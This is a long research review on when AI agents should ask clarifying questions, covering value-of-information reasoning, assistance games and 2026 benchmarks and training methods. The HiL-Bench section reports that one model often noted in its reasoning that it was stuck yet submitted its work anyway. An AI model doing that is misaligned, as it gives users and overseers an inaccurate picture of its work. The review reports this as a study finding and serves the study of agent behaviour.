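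Suppose the agent also doesn't know whether the manager will read the report on a phone or a laptop, and thinks the two equally likely. Asking about the device would remove 1 bit of uncertainty, more than asking about the quarter, but the question is worth 0 if the agent would send the same file either way. The question about the quarter is worth 24.

Information gain is still useful when nobody can say what a right or wrong result is worth. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) makes a related point about open-ended interviews, where an interviewer may want to learn something without having a particular decision to make. By contrast, an agent that has to deliver a report has a decision to make.

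Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compared the two measures. They gave agents ambiguous factual questions and a simulated user who had one meaning in mind. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the agent that used value of information reached its best score, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. The agent that used information gain asked up to 9 and stayed below 0.54. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods based on uncertainty came close in correctness but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Using value of information therefore mainly reduced the number of questions and only slightly improved the answers.

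The saving was larger in a second test, where the agent planned cooking tasks for a simulated user with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. The agent satisfied about half of the preferences, almost as many as an agent that always asked, while asking about one-eleventh as many questions.

Asking more questions can still be worthwhile when each takes little effort. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studied agents that turn a request into a database query. Accuracy rose from 64.9% when the agent had to ask two questions to 88.9% when it had to ask ten, an average of 3 percentage points per additional question. Of the ten questions, however, an average of 2.9 concerned details that didn't matter and 1.8 were ones the user couldn't answer. Whether the last few were worth asking depends on how much harm a wrong query would do and how patient the user is.

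### When the user can correct the result

The calculation so far assumes that a wrong report stays wrong. Suppose instead that the manager always notices the mistake and that having it fixed reduces the payoff by 10. A wrong guess is then worth 90, and guessing is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 90 = 97. Asking is worth 100 − 5 = 95, so the agent should guess and let the manager correct it.

This depends on the manager noticing the error, which is far from certain when the two reports are so similar. If the manager catches it only half the time, a wrong guess is worth 55 on average and guessing is worth 86.5 overall, so the agent should ask.

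Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built corrections into their method and repeated the factual-question test with a simulated user who could reject a wrong answer and explain what was wrong. With Llama 3.1 8B, the agent scored 0.57 using 3.6 questions and corrections in total, while the information-gain agent scored 0.58 using 6.9. Of the methods tested on that model, only the one based on the value of information used fewer questions and corrections in total once the user could correct it. However, the simulated user always checked the answer, which favors a policy of acting first.

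### Why asking follows from not knowing the goal

In these examples, someone gives the agent a rule for asking. An assistance game sets up the task so that the agent has a reason to ask without one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. The human knows what that is, but the robot starts with only a set of possibilities and their probabilities.

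In one of their examples, the human wants some mixture of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If it knows only that every value of θ is equally likely, it should make 50 of each, for a reward of 50. If it knew θ, it could make 90 of one item whenever the preference was strong enough, and its average reward would be about 68. The robot shares the human's reward, so finding out what the human wants is worth about 18 to it. It should ask if asking would reduce the reward by less than that.

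A robot that is certain of its goal has no reason to ask about it. If the designer fixes the robot's objective as "make paperclips", a question about staples can only waste time. So Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the robot uncertain about the goal instead of giving it a best guess to pursue.

The human also has a reason to communicate. In the example, the human goes first and can make two items. Someone with θ = 0.51, working alone, would do slightly better making two paperclips. But a robot that took this as ordinary efficient behavior would conclude that the human probably likes paperclips a lot, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each to show near indifference, the robot can make 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second. A manager who takes a minute to write "fiscal, for the board" makes the same kind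 of trade.

Developers usually train chatbots by having people rate responses and rewarding the model for high ratings. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that rewarding the model for a single highly rated response discourages it from asking clarifying questions. They instead trained an assistant on an assistance game in Minecraft, where it had to help build a house without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans was the right one. The assistant reduced a simulated builder's actions from about 200 to 158, and the pair completed 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the builder alone. In a separate study, it also reduced the number of actions real players needed.

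The assistant learned by watching the player and asked no questions in words. When it had built the walls too high and a player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks. The experiment supports the idea that uncertainty about the goal makes an assistant responsive to the user, but it doesn't test clarifying questions. It also depended on a good model of how people behave, and an agent that wrongly predicts how its user will answer can misjudge the value of a question.

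### What is best on average can fail the same people every time

If 95% of managers at a company mean fiscal quarters, then by the reasoning in the worked example, the agent should guess fiscal. Managers who use calendar quarters then get the wrong report every time. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study this problem in a simple model.

Each user has n yes-or-no preferences about the output, such as which kinds of places to include in a travel plan. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but each preference has a probability p of differing from that of the user's group. The system asks about k preferences and guesses the rest. If it guesses B of them wrong, the user's benefit is

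U = n − k − B.

A question therefore costs as much as a wrong guess.

Suppose a system must satisfy six preferences, 90% of users belong to the majority group, and users within each group have the same preferences. If the system asks nothing and follows the majority, 90% of users get a benefit of 6 and 10% get 0, for an average of 5.4. Asking one question reveals the user's group but reduces the benefit by 1, so everyone gets 5. Asking nothing is better on average, although it gets every preference of the minority wrong. With 30 preferences, asking one question is better, because everyone gets 29, compared with an average of 27 when the system asks nothing.

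The main result is that asking no questions can be best on average even when questions would greatly help the minority. In some cases this holds for every value of p. Individual differences also make each answer less informative about the remaining preferences, so even with two equally large groups, asking stops being worthwhile at some value of p.

Park and colleagues then gave extra weight to users who do badly. When individual differences are small, the best number of questions rises at first as this weight increases, but eventually falls back to zero. As long as p is above zero, an unlucky user might disagree with every guess, and that user's benefit is 0 however many questions the system asks. Asking questions therefore cannot improve the worst possible outcome in this model.

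That last result depends on a high penalty for asking questions. The researchers also used real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, and counted each question as 0.3 of a wrong guess. Four questions gave the highest average benefit. As the researchers put more weight on the users who did badly, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. For a company's agent, it may be practical to remember the answer, because asking each calendar-quarter manager one question is a small burden if the agent never has to repeat it.

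### How an answer loses value as work proceeds

An answer is worth less once the agent has done work that depends on it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t)).

VOI(0) is the value of the answer at the start, and VOI(t) is its value at time t. The paper calculates C(t), the share of the work already done that depends on the missing item, from the actions taken so far. Taken literally, this would make an answer worthless after a single dependent step, so C(t) makes more sense as a share of the whole task.

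Suppose the sales report takes 20 steps. The first four, such as finding the ledger and opening the template, are the same for either quarter, and the other 16 depend on the months. The answer is worth 24 at the start and can still be worth that much after step 4. By the end of step 12, the agent has done eight of the 20 steps using its guess, so C is 0.4 and the answer is worth at most 14.4. After step 20, C is 0.8 and the answer is worth at most 4.8, slightly less than the cost of asking.

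The formula assumes that the agent can't undo its work. But the agent could rerun a spreadsheet on the right months in a minute, which would make a late answer worth more than 4.8. This assumption is more realistic once the agent has emailed the report or deleted a file. The value of an answer can also fall faster than the formula allows if reversing the work takes a lot of effort.

To measure the decline, Gulati and colleagues took 84 of the incomplete tasks from LHAW and turned off the agent's tool for asking questions. They then supplied the missing information at a point they chose, by inserting a message from the user such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." This separates the value of the information from the agent's ability to notice that it needs it.

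The researchers ran each task under seven conditions. The agent had the full instructions from the start, never received the missing information, or received it 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. These percentages are relative to the average number of actions the same model took with full instructions. The researchers ran each condition three times and counted a success if at least one attempt worked. They tested three models on all the tasks and a fourth on one benchmark, for a total of 6,048 runs.

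They expected information about the goal to lose its value quickly, because almost every later step depends on it. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet without specifying the format. Halfway through, two of three models had started producing the wrong format and had to discard three to five actions. They expected information about inputs to stay useful longer, because fewer steps depend on it and the agent can often find it. For example, an agent that doesn't know which database table holds the customers can list the tables and look.

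The table shows success rates in percent for these two kinds of information. Each case is a combination of a task and a model.

| Benchmark | Missing | Cases | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Goal | 18 | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas | Input | 28 | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
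| TheAgentCompany | Goal | 65 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| TheAgentCompany | Input | 50 | 29 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Goal | 21 | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Input | 24 | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a run raised success by 38 points over never learning it. The gain fell to 10 points at 30% and disappeared by 70%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that goal information loses most of its value after the first 10% of a run, while input information remains useful until about halfway.

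The conclusion about goals is well supported on MCP-Atlas. Its tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark nearly always came after the first action. Agents should settle the goal before starting, since the study can't show how long they could wait in a task of several hundred steps.

The evidence that input information stays useful for longer is weaker. On MCP-Atlas, it raised success by 13 points when it came 10% of the way through the task, but by only 3 points at both 30% and 50%. With 28 cases, 3 points is about one case. On SWE-Bench Pro, late information about the goal helped more than late information about the input, raising success by 25 points at 90% compared with 12. Some repairs in that benchmark took a single action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment and their timing could not affect the result.

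TheAgentCompany adds little evidence, because agents usually failed even with full instructions. Results for missing background knowledge rest on only 17 cases in two benchmarks. The sales manager's quarter is most like a missing constraint, a category that in this study includes the period a request covers. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents missing a constraint succeeded in 56% of cases if they were never told it, 81% if told 10% of the way through, and 68% if told 90% of the way through. On MCP-Atlas, agents did no better even when they had the constraints from the start, so timing couldn't matter.

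The abstract also states that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The full results mostly don't support this. Late answers often helped little but rarely did clear harm. Across all kinds of information, success was lower than with no answer in 6 of the 22 results for answers given at 70% and 90%, and in three of those six the difference was one point.

Agents wasted more work when answers came later. On TheAgentCompany, every action taken before the 10% mark also appeared in the runs with full instructions, but by the 90% mark, 21.7% of actions did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the number of actions missing from the runs with full instructions rose from 0.7 to 10.4 per run. Some of these actions may have been useful exploration, so the figures are upper estimates of the waste.

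### When models asked on their own

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask. Each model completed 100 sessions on incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany, with a simulated user who could supply the missing information.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average time of first question | Successful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
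| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | not given |

On average, the models that asked did so long after the 10% mark. By then, going by the MCP-Atlas results, an answer about the goal would have lost most of its value. The prompt told the models that the task might be missing critical information and that they should use the tool to ask for it, so they could well ask less often without that instruction. The models are from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

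The paper describes GPT-5.2 as over-asking, but the model asked nothing in 48% of sessions, even though every task was missing something. Its questions were also often specific, such as whether to use the fiscal or the calendar first quarter. Claude succeeded more often while asking less, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that Claude's questions were better.

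It is also uncertain how much harm the late questions did in these tasks. In the forced-timing runs on TheAgentCompany, telling the agent the goal made no reliable difference at any point in the run. The case for asking earlier on TheAgentCompany rests on the results from the other benchmarks and on the wasted work.

### Asking while other work continues

An agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can continue with the parts of the task that don't depend on the user's reply. It can also search the user's records and withdraw the question if it finds the answer before the user replies.

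In this model, having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask sooner. In one of the paper's examples, there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and one search settles whether they do. The user is available half of the time. The model assigns a penalty of 1 to sending a question, to answering it and to each period of delay, and a penalty of 0.1 to a search. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, since it would otherwise just be waiting. An agent with one period of other work should ask immediately, because the user may answer while it works, and searching would delay that work. Asking first raises the chance that the user has to answer from 50% to 75%, but the total penalty is lower.

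For the sales report, the agent would ask about the quarter at once and prepare the template while waiting for the manager's reply. It can't work during the wait if the question tool pauses the run until the user answers, as AskUserQuestion does.

The model also shows how long an agent with no other work should search before asking the user. If there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and a 50% chance that each search finds it if it is there, each failure makes the next search less likely to succeed. The agent should ask at once if the cost of notifying the user is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if the cost is 3, and after three if it is 8.

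Whether a question is worth asking also depends on who else needs the same person. Suppose a user can answer one question at a time for several agents. Agent A's task is urgent, but A has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Agent B's task is less urgent, but B has only a 10% chance. If these are the only two agents, the user should answer A first. If a third agent, C, can get its answer only from the user, the user should answer B first, because A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the user free for C. No score calculated for each question separately can produce the right order in both cases.

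Wang and colleagues therefore estimate how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other, and choose actions that keep the total cost low. In 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, their method's cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible. Its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. The calculation assumes that the agents know how likely a search is to succeed and that every answer is correct. An agent working from a manager's untidy folders would have to estimate both the chance that a search succeeds and the chance that an answer is correct.

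## Do agents ask the right questions, and can they be trained to?

For a question to improve the sales report, an agent has to do three things. It has to notice that "second quarter" could mean two periods. It has to ask about the quarter rather than whether the manager will read the report on a phone. Then it has to apply the answer by using the May to July figures wherever they're needed. A success rate alone doesn't show which of these skills an agent lacks, so several studies from 2026 try to measure them separately.

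### Noticing a gap and acting on it

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) introduced three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks. One request asks for the number of "quick pit stops", but the database has no cutoff for what counts as quick. Agents could ask questions through a tool that stood in for a colleague. The tool returned the missing fact if a question targeted one of the gaps, and "irrelevant question" otherwise.

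The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, combines recall (the share of gaps the agent asked about) with precision (the share of its questions that concerned a gap):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Asking too many or too few questions lowers an agent's score. Suppose a task has five gaps. An agent that asks 50 questions and uncovers four of the gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. An agent that asks one question and uncovers one gap has 100% precision but only 20% recall, so it scores 33%.

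The table shows how four models from early 2026 did on the database tasks. A task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
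| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

No model passed more than 9.4% of the programming tasks when it had to ask questions. The drops are large partly because an agent has to close every gap to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of finding each of four gaps finds all four only 13% of the time. Recall and precision are better measures than the pass rate of how well a model asks.

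Low recall can mean that an agent didn't notice a gap, or that it noticed but didn't raise it. To tell these apart, Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly worked from a wrong belief and showed no sign of doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognized the problem. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a set of 156 scenarios, every model likewise stopped to ask less often when it was acting than when it was judging a proposed action. A model's opinion about when an agent should ask is therefore a poor predictor of when that model will ask.

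Many gaps also become visible only during the work. When Trinh's team gave Opus 4.6 the database requests without access to the databases, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions before opening a file would miss most of these gaps. But Gulati and colleagues' results suggest that an agent should settle the goal early. A reasonable compromise is to explore first and ask questions before making any changes, as Claude agents do in plan mode.

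### Finding the facts that change the plan

An agent can ask many relevant questions and still miss the one that matters. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) introduced Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. In one task, an agent plans the morning's rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 can return as late as 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. Only the operator, who requested the plan, knows this. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which doesn't change the best plan, though it sounds just as important. The researchers call this kind of look-alike a twin.

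Optimization software, known as a solver, works out which facts matter. It gives each plan a loss of 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise the loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The importance of a fact is its regret, the loss that even the safest plan risks when the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds:

regret = the minimum over plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't).

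Suppose the shortest route is 100 km if vehicle 1 can return late and 120 km if it can't. The safest plan is the 120 km route, which works in both cases but is 20% longer than necessary if the vehicle can return late, so the regret is 0.2. Unlike the value of information, regret can be calculated without probabilities, because it is based on the worst case instead of the average. A regret of zero means that one plan is best in both cases, so the agent has no reason to ask.

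A fact can greatly reduce profit and still have zero regret, meaning that an agent loses nothing by not knowing it. In a candy-blending task, today's price of glucose syrup lowers the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the most profitable blend stays the same.

The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so the agent can learn the decisive fact by asking "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" but not by asking "Any other constraints?" The table shows results from before the operator had rejected any plan, except for the number of questions, which covers the whole task.

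| Model | Questions per task | Decisive facts learned | Twins learned | First plan unworkable | Loss of first plan | Loss when told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

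The models could solve most of the planning problems once they had the facts. Without them, even GPT-6.1 Sol started with an unworkable plan on more than half of the tasks. It learned decisive facts only 11 percentage points more often than twins, and the uncertainty ranges overlap (42–63% for decisive facts and 30–53% for twins). On the 17 larger tasks for which the solver could prove which plan was best, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions and showed no preference for decisive facts, learning 37% of them and 39% of the twins.

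Asking about a twin isn't always a mistake, though. Until the agent asks, it can't know whether vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which is harmless, or by 9:00, which might not be. Tang and colleagues usually calculate regret for the actual fact, not for every answer the agent might expect, so even an ideal agent would learn some twins. But these agents had their own solver, and could have used it to test which return times would change the plan before using up the operator's limit of 15 messages.

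After a rejection, agents could revise their plan up to twice, which hid many of the differences in how they asked questions. GLM-5.3 Flash, which hardly asked anything, reduced its loss from 0.98 to 0.62. The other three agents' losses started between 0.60 and 0.82 and ended between 0.42 and 0.45. Tang's team therefore scores question-asking by the first plan and reports the last plan separately as a measure of recovery.

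### How real people reply

Tang and colleagues also recruited 19 people to play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planning agent. When the agent submitted a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact needed to correct it. A standard simulated user with the same notes and rules left that fact out of only 7% of such replies. People also wrote less, about 24 characters per reply compared with 35, not counting spaces and punctuation.

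A simulated user that explains every failure makes it easy for an agent to succeed without asking, because the agent can submit a guess and wait for the correction. A benchmark with such users probably overstates how well agents recover when they fail to ask a question they should have asked. However, the 43% covers only replies to wrong plans, not answers to the agent's questions, so it doesn't directly undermine the results from LHAW, where the simulated user answered questions about deleted passages.

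The effect on the plans themselves was small and mixed. The agent's first plans were unworkable in 33% of sessions with people and 49% of runs with the standard simulated user. After correction, the rates for final plans were about equal, at 7.6% with people and 6.1% with the simulated user.

Tang's team used the human sessions to build a second, calibrated simulated user, which leaves out the correcting fact 48% of the time. In a comparison on 24 tasks, the agent's first plan was unworkable on 14 with the standard user and 16 with the calibrated one. When the agent had all the facts from the start, its first plan was unworkable on no more than two tasks with either user. The main finding, that missing information causes most of the failures, therefore holds with both simulated users.

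The participants were not dispatchers or hospital managers. They read the facts from notes, and the software could show them whether a plan would work. An expert who already knew the facts might volunteer more information, or might reject a bad plan even more curtly.

### Asking for what helps and what the user knows

In software repair, the missing information is less clear-cut than a return time, and the person who reports a fault often can't answer a technical question about it. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured which information helps a coding agent and which questions a user can answer. They read expert comments on 112 vague fault reports and found six kinds of missing information. They took 500 complete reports, removed different combinations of these six kinds, and ran an agent on 700 of the resulting versions. The agent repaired 43.8% of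 the faults with complete reports and 23.7% with incomplete ones.

They divided this loss among the six kinds of information using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither the error message nor the software version, 40% with only the message, 25% with only the version, and 50% with both. The message adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 22.5. The version adds 5 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its value is 7.5. The two values add up to the full 30-point gain.

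The table shows what share of the weight, and of each model's questions, went to each of the six kinds. Clariti is a small model the researchers trained to ask questions.

| Information | Weight | GPT-5's questions | Clariti's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages and other signs of the fault | 34.0% | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to implement the repair | 18.4% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software version and environment | 16.3% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
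| Steps to reproduce the fault | 14.3% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behavior | 10.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 6.5% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

An error message often points to the file or line that failed, which may be why it matters so much. The version was missing from only 3% of the vague reports, yet it carried the third-largest weight. An agent that asks most often about the details people most often omit could therefore ask about the wrong things. The ranking is tentative because the uncertainty ranges overlap. The weights also average the size of each effect without its sign, so they show how strongly a kind of information predicts the outcome but don't by themselves show that it helps.

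To study which questions a user could answer, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 incomplete reports. They counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the incomplete one didn't. Answerable questions tended to be about things the user could see or do. For example, a user can share the stack trace (the record of where a program failed) but usually can't give the middleware execution order. It is also easier for a user to supply a ten-line script that shows the fault than to describe the whole system. The differences between answerable and unanswerable questions were statistically significant but small. The complete report is also only a rough guide to what a user can answer, since someone who never mentioned their Python version could probably look it up.

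As the models asked more questions, a smaller share of them were answerable and the success rate leveled off. Clariti's training therefore rewards quality over quantity. The researchers first showed Qwen3 8B, a small open model, 3,000 examples of useful questions. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The rating had four equal parts:

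- Does the report already contain the answer?
- Are the questions specific to this report and different from each other?
- Could the user answer them?
- Do they concern information that carries a high weight?

A set of questions had to pass each check before it could earn credit for the next. This stopped the model from relying on easy questions, such as those asking for facts already in the report, which a user can always answer.

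On 250 incomplete reports, the coding agent succeeded 22.4% of the time without questions, 35.6% with GPT-5's questions and 36.8% with Clariti's. With complete reports, it succeeded 41.6% of the time. Clariti's lead over GPT-5 amounts to three reports, so its main advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions, an average of 3.0 compared with 5.1. By the study's measure, only 37% of Clariti's questions were answerable, about the same as for GPT-5. When the researchers left answerability out of the training, success fell to 24.4%, almost as low as without questions.

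A simulated user answered all the questions in one round, before the coding agent started work. The study therefore shows how to choose a first set of questions but doesn't test whether a model can follow up on a vague reply.

### Answering too soon

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests what models do after a user first replies to a clarifying question. It uses 1,020 ambiguous requests and simulated users who may be precise, vague, off-topic, self-contradictory, factually wrong, or unwilling to answer. At each turn, the model must either ask a question or answer the request.

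On average, the ten models made worse choices later in the conversation. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 78% of the time on the first turn and 56% on the third. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 87% to 21%. The third turn includes only users whose replies generally called for another question, so most errors there come from answering too soon. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, fell from 89% to 64% on the second turn and recovered to 80% on the third.

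Luo and colleagues conclude that models ask too little, but their results for individual users are more mixed. With users who gave precise replies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the right choice only 37% of the time, because it tended to keep asking. With users who refused to answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 15% of the time. Unlike Claude, Qwen 2.5 7B usually answered no matter what the user had said, so it was right 97% of the time with precise users and 37% with vague ones. These models date from 2024 and 2025. The scoring also treats another question as the right response to a vague reply, although a real user who has been vague twice may just want an answer.

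### Why ordinary training favors an immediate answer

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that preference training, which rewards a chatbot for single replies that people rate highly, discourages it from asking questions. When people compare a full answer with a question, the answer looks more useful. They never see the question's benefit, because it appears only after the user has replied and the model has answered again.

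In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculated that this was the explanation and proposed an early remedy. They judged a clarifying question by the answer it led to. Suppose four people ask who won the football championship, and two of them mean soccer while the other two mean American football. A direct answer about soccer satisfies two people. If the model asks which sport they mean and then answers correctly, it satisfies all four, so training should prefer the question. If all four had meant soccer, the question and the direct answer would tie. They broke ties in favor of the direct answer so that the model had no incentive to ask needlessly.

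They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using simulated replies instead of human ones. Compared with models given ordinary preference training, these models' answers matched what different users wanted about 5% better, and the models were about 3% more accurate in deciding whether to ask a clarifying question. The gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the new training also gave the models more information about what each user wanted.

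Other researchers extended the idea to longer conversations. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri and colleagues, 2024) selected questions that made a good personalized response more likely. *CollabLLM* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) included later turns in the reward, which combined task success, conversational efficiency and user engagement.

### CLEAT: rewarding the difference a question makes

Judging a question by what happens afterward has a flaw. If an agent asks about the user's favorite airline and then books the right flight, the question gets credit even if the agent would have booked the same flight anyway. CLEAT, a method from October 2026, addresses this by comparing asking with not asking. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, who are not the AM-Bench researchers, define the value of a question as

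value of asking = average result after asking − average result after proceeding.

Both averages come from the same agent at the same point in the same conversation, with a simulated user who has the same goal. Suppose the agent must choose between two flights on one airline that arrive at different times. Without asking anything, it books the right flight in one of four attempts. From the same point, it then asks when the user has to arrive and books the right flight in three of four attempts. The value of that question is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the agent asks about the airline instead and still succeeds in one of four attempts, the value of that question is 0, even if the answer reveals a lot about the user.

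The agent can still ask its own questions when it proceeds, so the comparison measures what a particular question adds to the agent's usual behavior. This includes the facts in the answer and any effect of the exchange itself.

This also tests whether the agent can use an answer. The value of information in the previous section assumes that the agent makes the best possible decision with what it learns. A real agent may ignore the answer or misread it, in which case the question has no value or even does harm. A question's value can also change during training, rising if the agent gets better at using the answer and falling if it gets better at doing the task without it.

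CLEAT trains two models together. One is the agent. The other is a controller, a smaller model that predicts the value of each possible question. Training repeats these steps:

1. A fixed component lists what the agent could ask about, such as the travel date or the budget.
2. The method picks two items from the list. The controller's predictions guide the first choice. The second ignores them, so that questions the controller underrates still get a chance.
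3. The agent continues the conversation at least once after each question, and at least twice without either.
4. The differences in results teach the controller to predict the value of a question.
5. The same results train the agent. Training makes its actions more likely if they did better than the average run without the extra question, and less likely if they did worse. A correction allows for the fact that the method tries some questions more often than others.
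6. The improved agent produces new runs, which give the controller up-to-date values to learn from.

After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value, then chooses again after each reply. When no question has a predicted value above zero, the agent continues without asking.

Huang and colleagues tested CLEAT with the small open model Qwen3 4B against 13 alternatives, including the untrained model. CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings, five of which are shown below.

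| Setting | Untrained model | Best alternative | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7% | 50.5% | 63.7% |
| Recognizing incomplete requests | 65.7% | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Answering questions with missing information | 38.7% | 46.3% | 48.4% |
| Airline customer service | 23.8% | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Telecom customer service | 20.0% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

CLEAT's lead in travel planning is large and consistent across three training runs. Its lead in telecom is smaller than the variation between runs, so it may be no better there than the next-best method. One alternative, which adapted Dong and colleagues' value-of-information rule without training the agent further, reached 49.2% in travel planning.

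The agent still scored 59.5% in travel planning without the controller, so it had learned something itself. Updating the controller during training also helped. Scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings where the researchers trained the controller once and then left it unchanged.

On questions with missing information, CLEAT still resolved every missing point only 35% of the time. It gave the right answer 48% of the time, so some of its correct answers depended on a guess.

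The method also accounts for the user's time only if the benchmark penalizes questions. Otherwise, the controller will ask a question even if the predicted gain in success is only a fraction of a point. Developers who put CLEAT into a product would need to add a penalty. Training requires repeated runs from the same moment with the same user, which is easy in a simulation but not with a person. The tests used only simulated users and models with at most 8 billion parameters.

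### Other ways to reward a question

An information-gain reward is simpler, because it doesn't require the agent to finish the task. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, give the model the user's true goal in writing during training and measure how likely the model finds that text before and after the user's reply. If G is the goal, L its length in tokens, x the conversation so far, Q the question and A the answer, the reward is

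R = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] / L.

A question earns a reward if the answer makes the true goal more probable. Not asking earns zero.

In training, the simulated user must give specific information only in reply to a specific, relevant question. If the user reveals the goal regardless of what the model asks, the model can be rewarded for empty questions. Deng and colleagues report that their method raised success in customer-service tasks by an average of 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps per task. They also tried rewarding questions that another language model judged to be good, but these were apparently not the questions the agent needed. In a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model asking the questions, average success was 15.4% without questions, 13.2% after training on the judge's ratings and 17.8% after training on information gain.

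Like other measures of information gain, this reward can favor questions that don't affect the decision, such as one about the user's favorite airline. In the CLEAT study, a model trained with this reward scored 43.8% in travel planning, 20 points below CLEAT. CLEAT's developers made that comparison, and the reward was originally meant for a separate model that only asks questions.

Real users may also stop answering. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant with simulated users whose patience varied. They took detailed descriptions of images, removed some details, and rewrote the rest as ordinary requests. The assistant could ask about one detail at a time until it stopped or the user refused to continue. It then wrote a full description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of removed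 details that appeared in that description, which encouraged it to ask about the most useful ones before the user lost patience.

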